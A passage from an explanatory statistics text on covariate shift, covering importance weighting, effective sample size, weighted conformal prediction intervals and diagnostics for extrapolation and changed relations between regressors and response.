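If the model is right, the true parameter value maximises the average log-likelihood at every x, so the weights do not change the target, but they do make the estimate noisier. When the true mean is linear, the estimation error in the new population is 2σ²/n for ordinary least squares and 2.4σ²/n for the weighted version. Shimodaira proved that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight when the model is wrong, and that equal weights are best when it is right.

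In samples of moderate size, the best choice lies between no weighting and full weighting. For the curve with a noise variance of 1, full weighting reduces the approximation error by 1/180 − 1/300, or 1/450, and raises the estimation error by about 0.4/n, so it helps only with more than about 180 cases. An analyst can weight partially by raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, and Shimodaira selects the weights with a variant of the information criterion. Cross-validation on the old cases needs weights too, because without them it estimates the error in the old population.

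The variance due to weighting grows quickly as the populations become more different. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example above, 100 cases count as 75. If X is normal and its mean moves by one standard deviation, 1,000 cases count as about 370, and if it moves by two, they count as about 18. If X moves from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2, the method does not work, because there are no old cases in the new range to weight.

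Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the case against weighting a correct model. Shimodaira had compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. Ge, Tang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of correct models, no method can improve on the worst-case error of ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. For wrong models, they proved that weighting is the best method in certain worst cases if the density ratio is bounded.

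They also argue that the result for correct models is becoming more relevant, because large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately right. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem requires the model to be right at the new regressor values, which a close fit to the old cases doesn't show. Flexibility also increases the estimation error when extrapolating. If the truth is X² plus noise, a parabola fitted to cases between 0 and 1 is a correct model, but its estimation error is 3σ²/n in that range and 255σ²/n between 1 and 2.

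### Intervals for the new population

Covariate shift affects the coverage of prediction intervals even when the predictions themselves are fine. In the example with two noise levels, if the noisy group makes up 90% of the new population instead of half, intervals with the calibrated half-width of 4.93 cover 91% of new cases.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the conformal method by weighting the held-out errors with the same density ratio. Here each noisy case gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each quiet case 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The half-width is 5.74, the error size below which 95% of the total weight lies. Coverage in the new population returns to 95%, though it still differs between the two groups.

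The total weight also includes the new case's own weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error. If 99 held-out cases have a weight of 1 each and the new case has a weight above about 5.2, the infinite error has more than 5% of the total weight and the interval is infinite. The analyst then knows that the old data contain too few cases like this one.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a linear model with five regressors. In each of 5,000 random splits of the data, they built 90% intervals and then drew a shifted test set by sampling cases at rates that depended on two of the regressors.

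| Interval | Test cases | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | same population | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, weights from logistic regression | shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, weights from random forests | shifted | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits with weighting than without it. The unweighted method's coverage on unshifted data varied by the same amount when it used only as many held-out cases as the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample size explains the extra variation.

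In practice nobody knows the true weights. To estimate them, the analyst trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones by their regressors, which doesn't require the new cases' responses. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Logistic regression had an advantage in the experiment because the shift had exactly the form it assumes. Random forests, a more flexible method, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99.

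*KMM-CP* (2026) points out that the finite-sample guarantee holds only when the weights are known. When they are estimated, coverage depends on the accuracy of the estimates. So a method that made no assumptions about the response now relies on a model of the regressors, which can also be wrong. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) adds that correct weights restore only the average coverage in the new population. It redesigns the weights to also reduce coverage errors at particular regressor values.

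### Detecting extrapolation

Jerald Lawless's *Comment on Models as Approximations, Parts I and II* (2019) discusses *transportability*, the question of whether results from one population carry over to another. In reply, Buja and colleagues suggested applying their reweighting diagnostic to the prediction for a new case instead of to a slope. If the prediction changes with the weights by more than chance would explain, the mean may be strongly curved or the new case may be an extrapolation.

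Suppose a line is fitted to Y = X² for X between 0 and 1. As the weights move from the first decile of X to the ninth, the prediction at X = 0.5 stays between 0.27 and 0.31, but the prediction at X = 1.5 rises from 0.96 to 1.58. This large change is a clear sign that the line is unreliable there. The true value at X = 1.5 is 2.25, so none of the reweighted lines predicts it well, and the analyst should not pick the most plausible one.

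The diagnostic can also miss an extrapolation. Suppose the observed values of a regressor lie between 0 and 1, and the mean is a straight line over that range but levels off above 1. Every reweighted fit gives the same line, and the prediction at 1.5 is wrong. With only a few regressors, an analyst should also check directly whether the new case lies among the old ones.

### When the relation itself changes

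All of these methods assume that the response depends on the regressors in the same way in both populations. Suppose X is still uniform from 0 to 1 but Y has become X² + 0.5. The old line now predicts too low everywhere, and its calibrated 95% interval misses every case. A classifier can't distinguish the old regressors from the new ones, so the estimated weights are all about 1 and the weighted interval is nearly the same as the old one.

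The thermometer example was a change of this kind. The thermometer worked the same way in both climates, but the best slope for predicting temperature from its reading differed.

Judging whether the relation will hold requires knowledge of the subject. Berk and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression to the number of charges that police filed against 10,000 people arrested in one urban area between 2007 and 2015. They noted that the laws, the procedures and the mix of offenders had stayed effectively the same over those years, and warned that predictions for data from a dissimilar source "may be wildly inaccurate". If the legislature created a new offence, the same conduct could lead to more charges, and no weighting of the old arrests would show how many more.

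The analyst then needs responses from the new population, though not necessarily many. In the shifted example, the old line's average error on some new cases would be close to 0.5, and adding this to every prediction corrects the line. Recalibrating the interval on at least 19 other new cases restores the 95% coverage guarantee. With many new cases, the half-width would return to 0.142.
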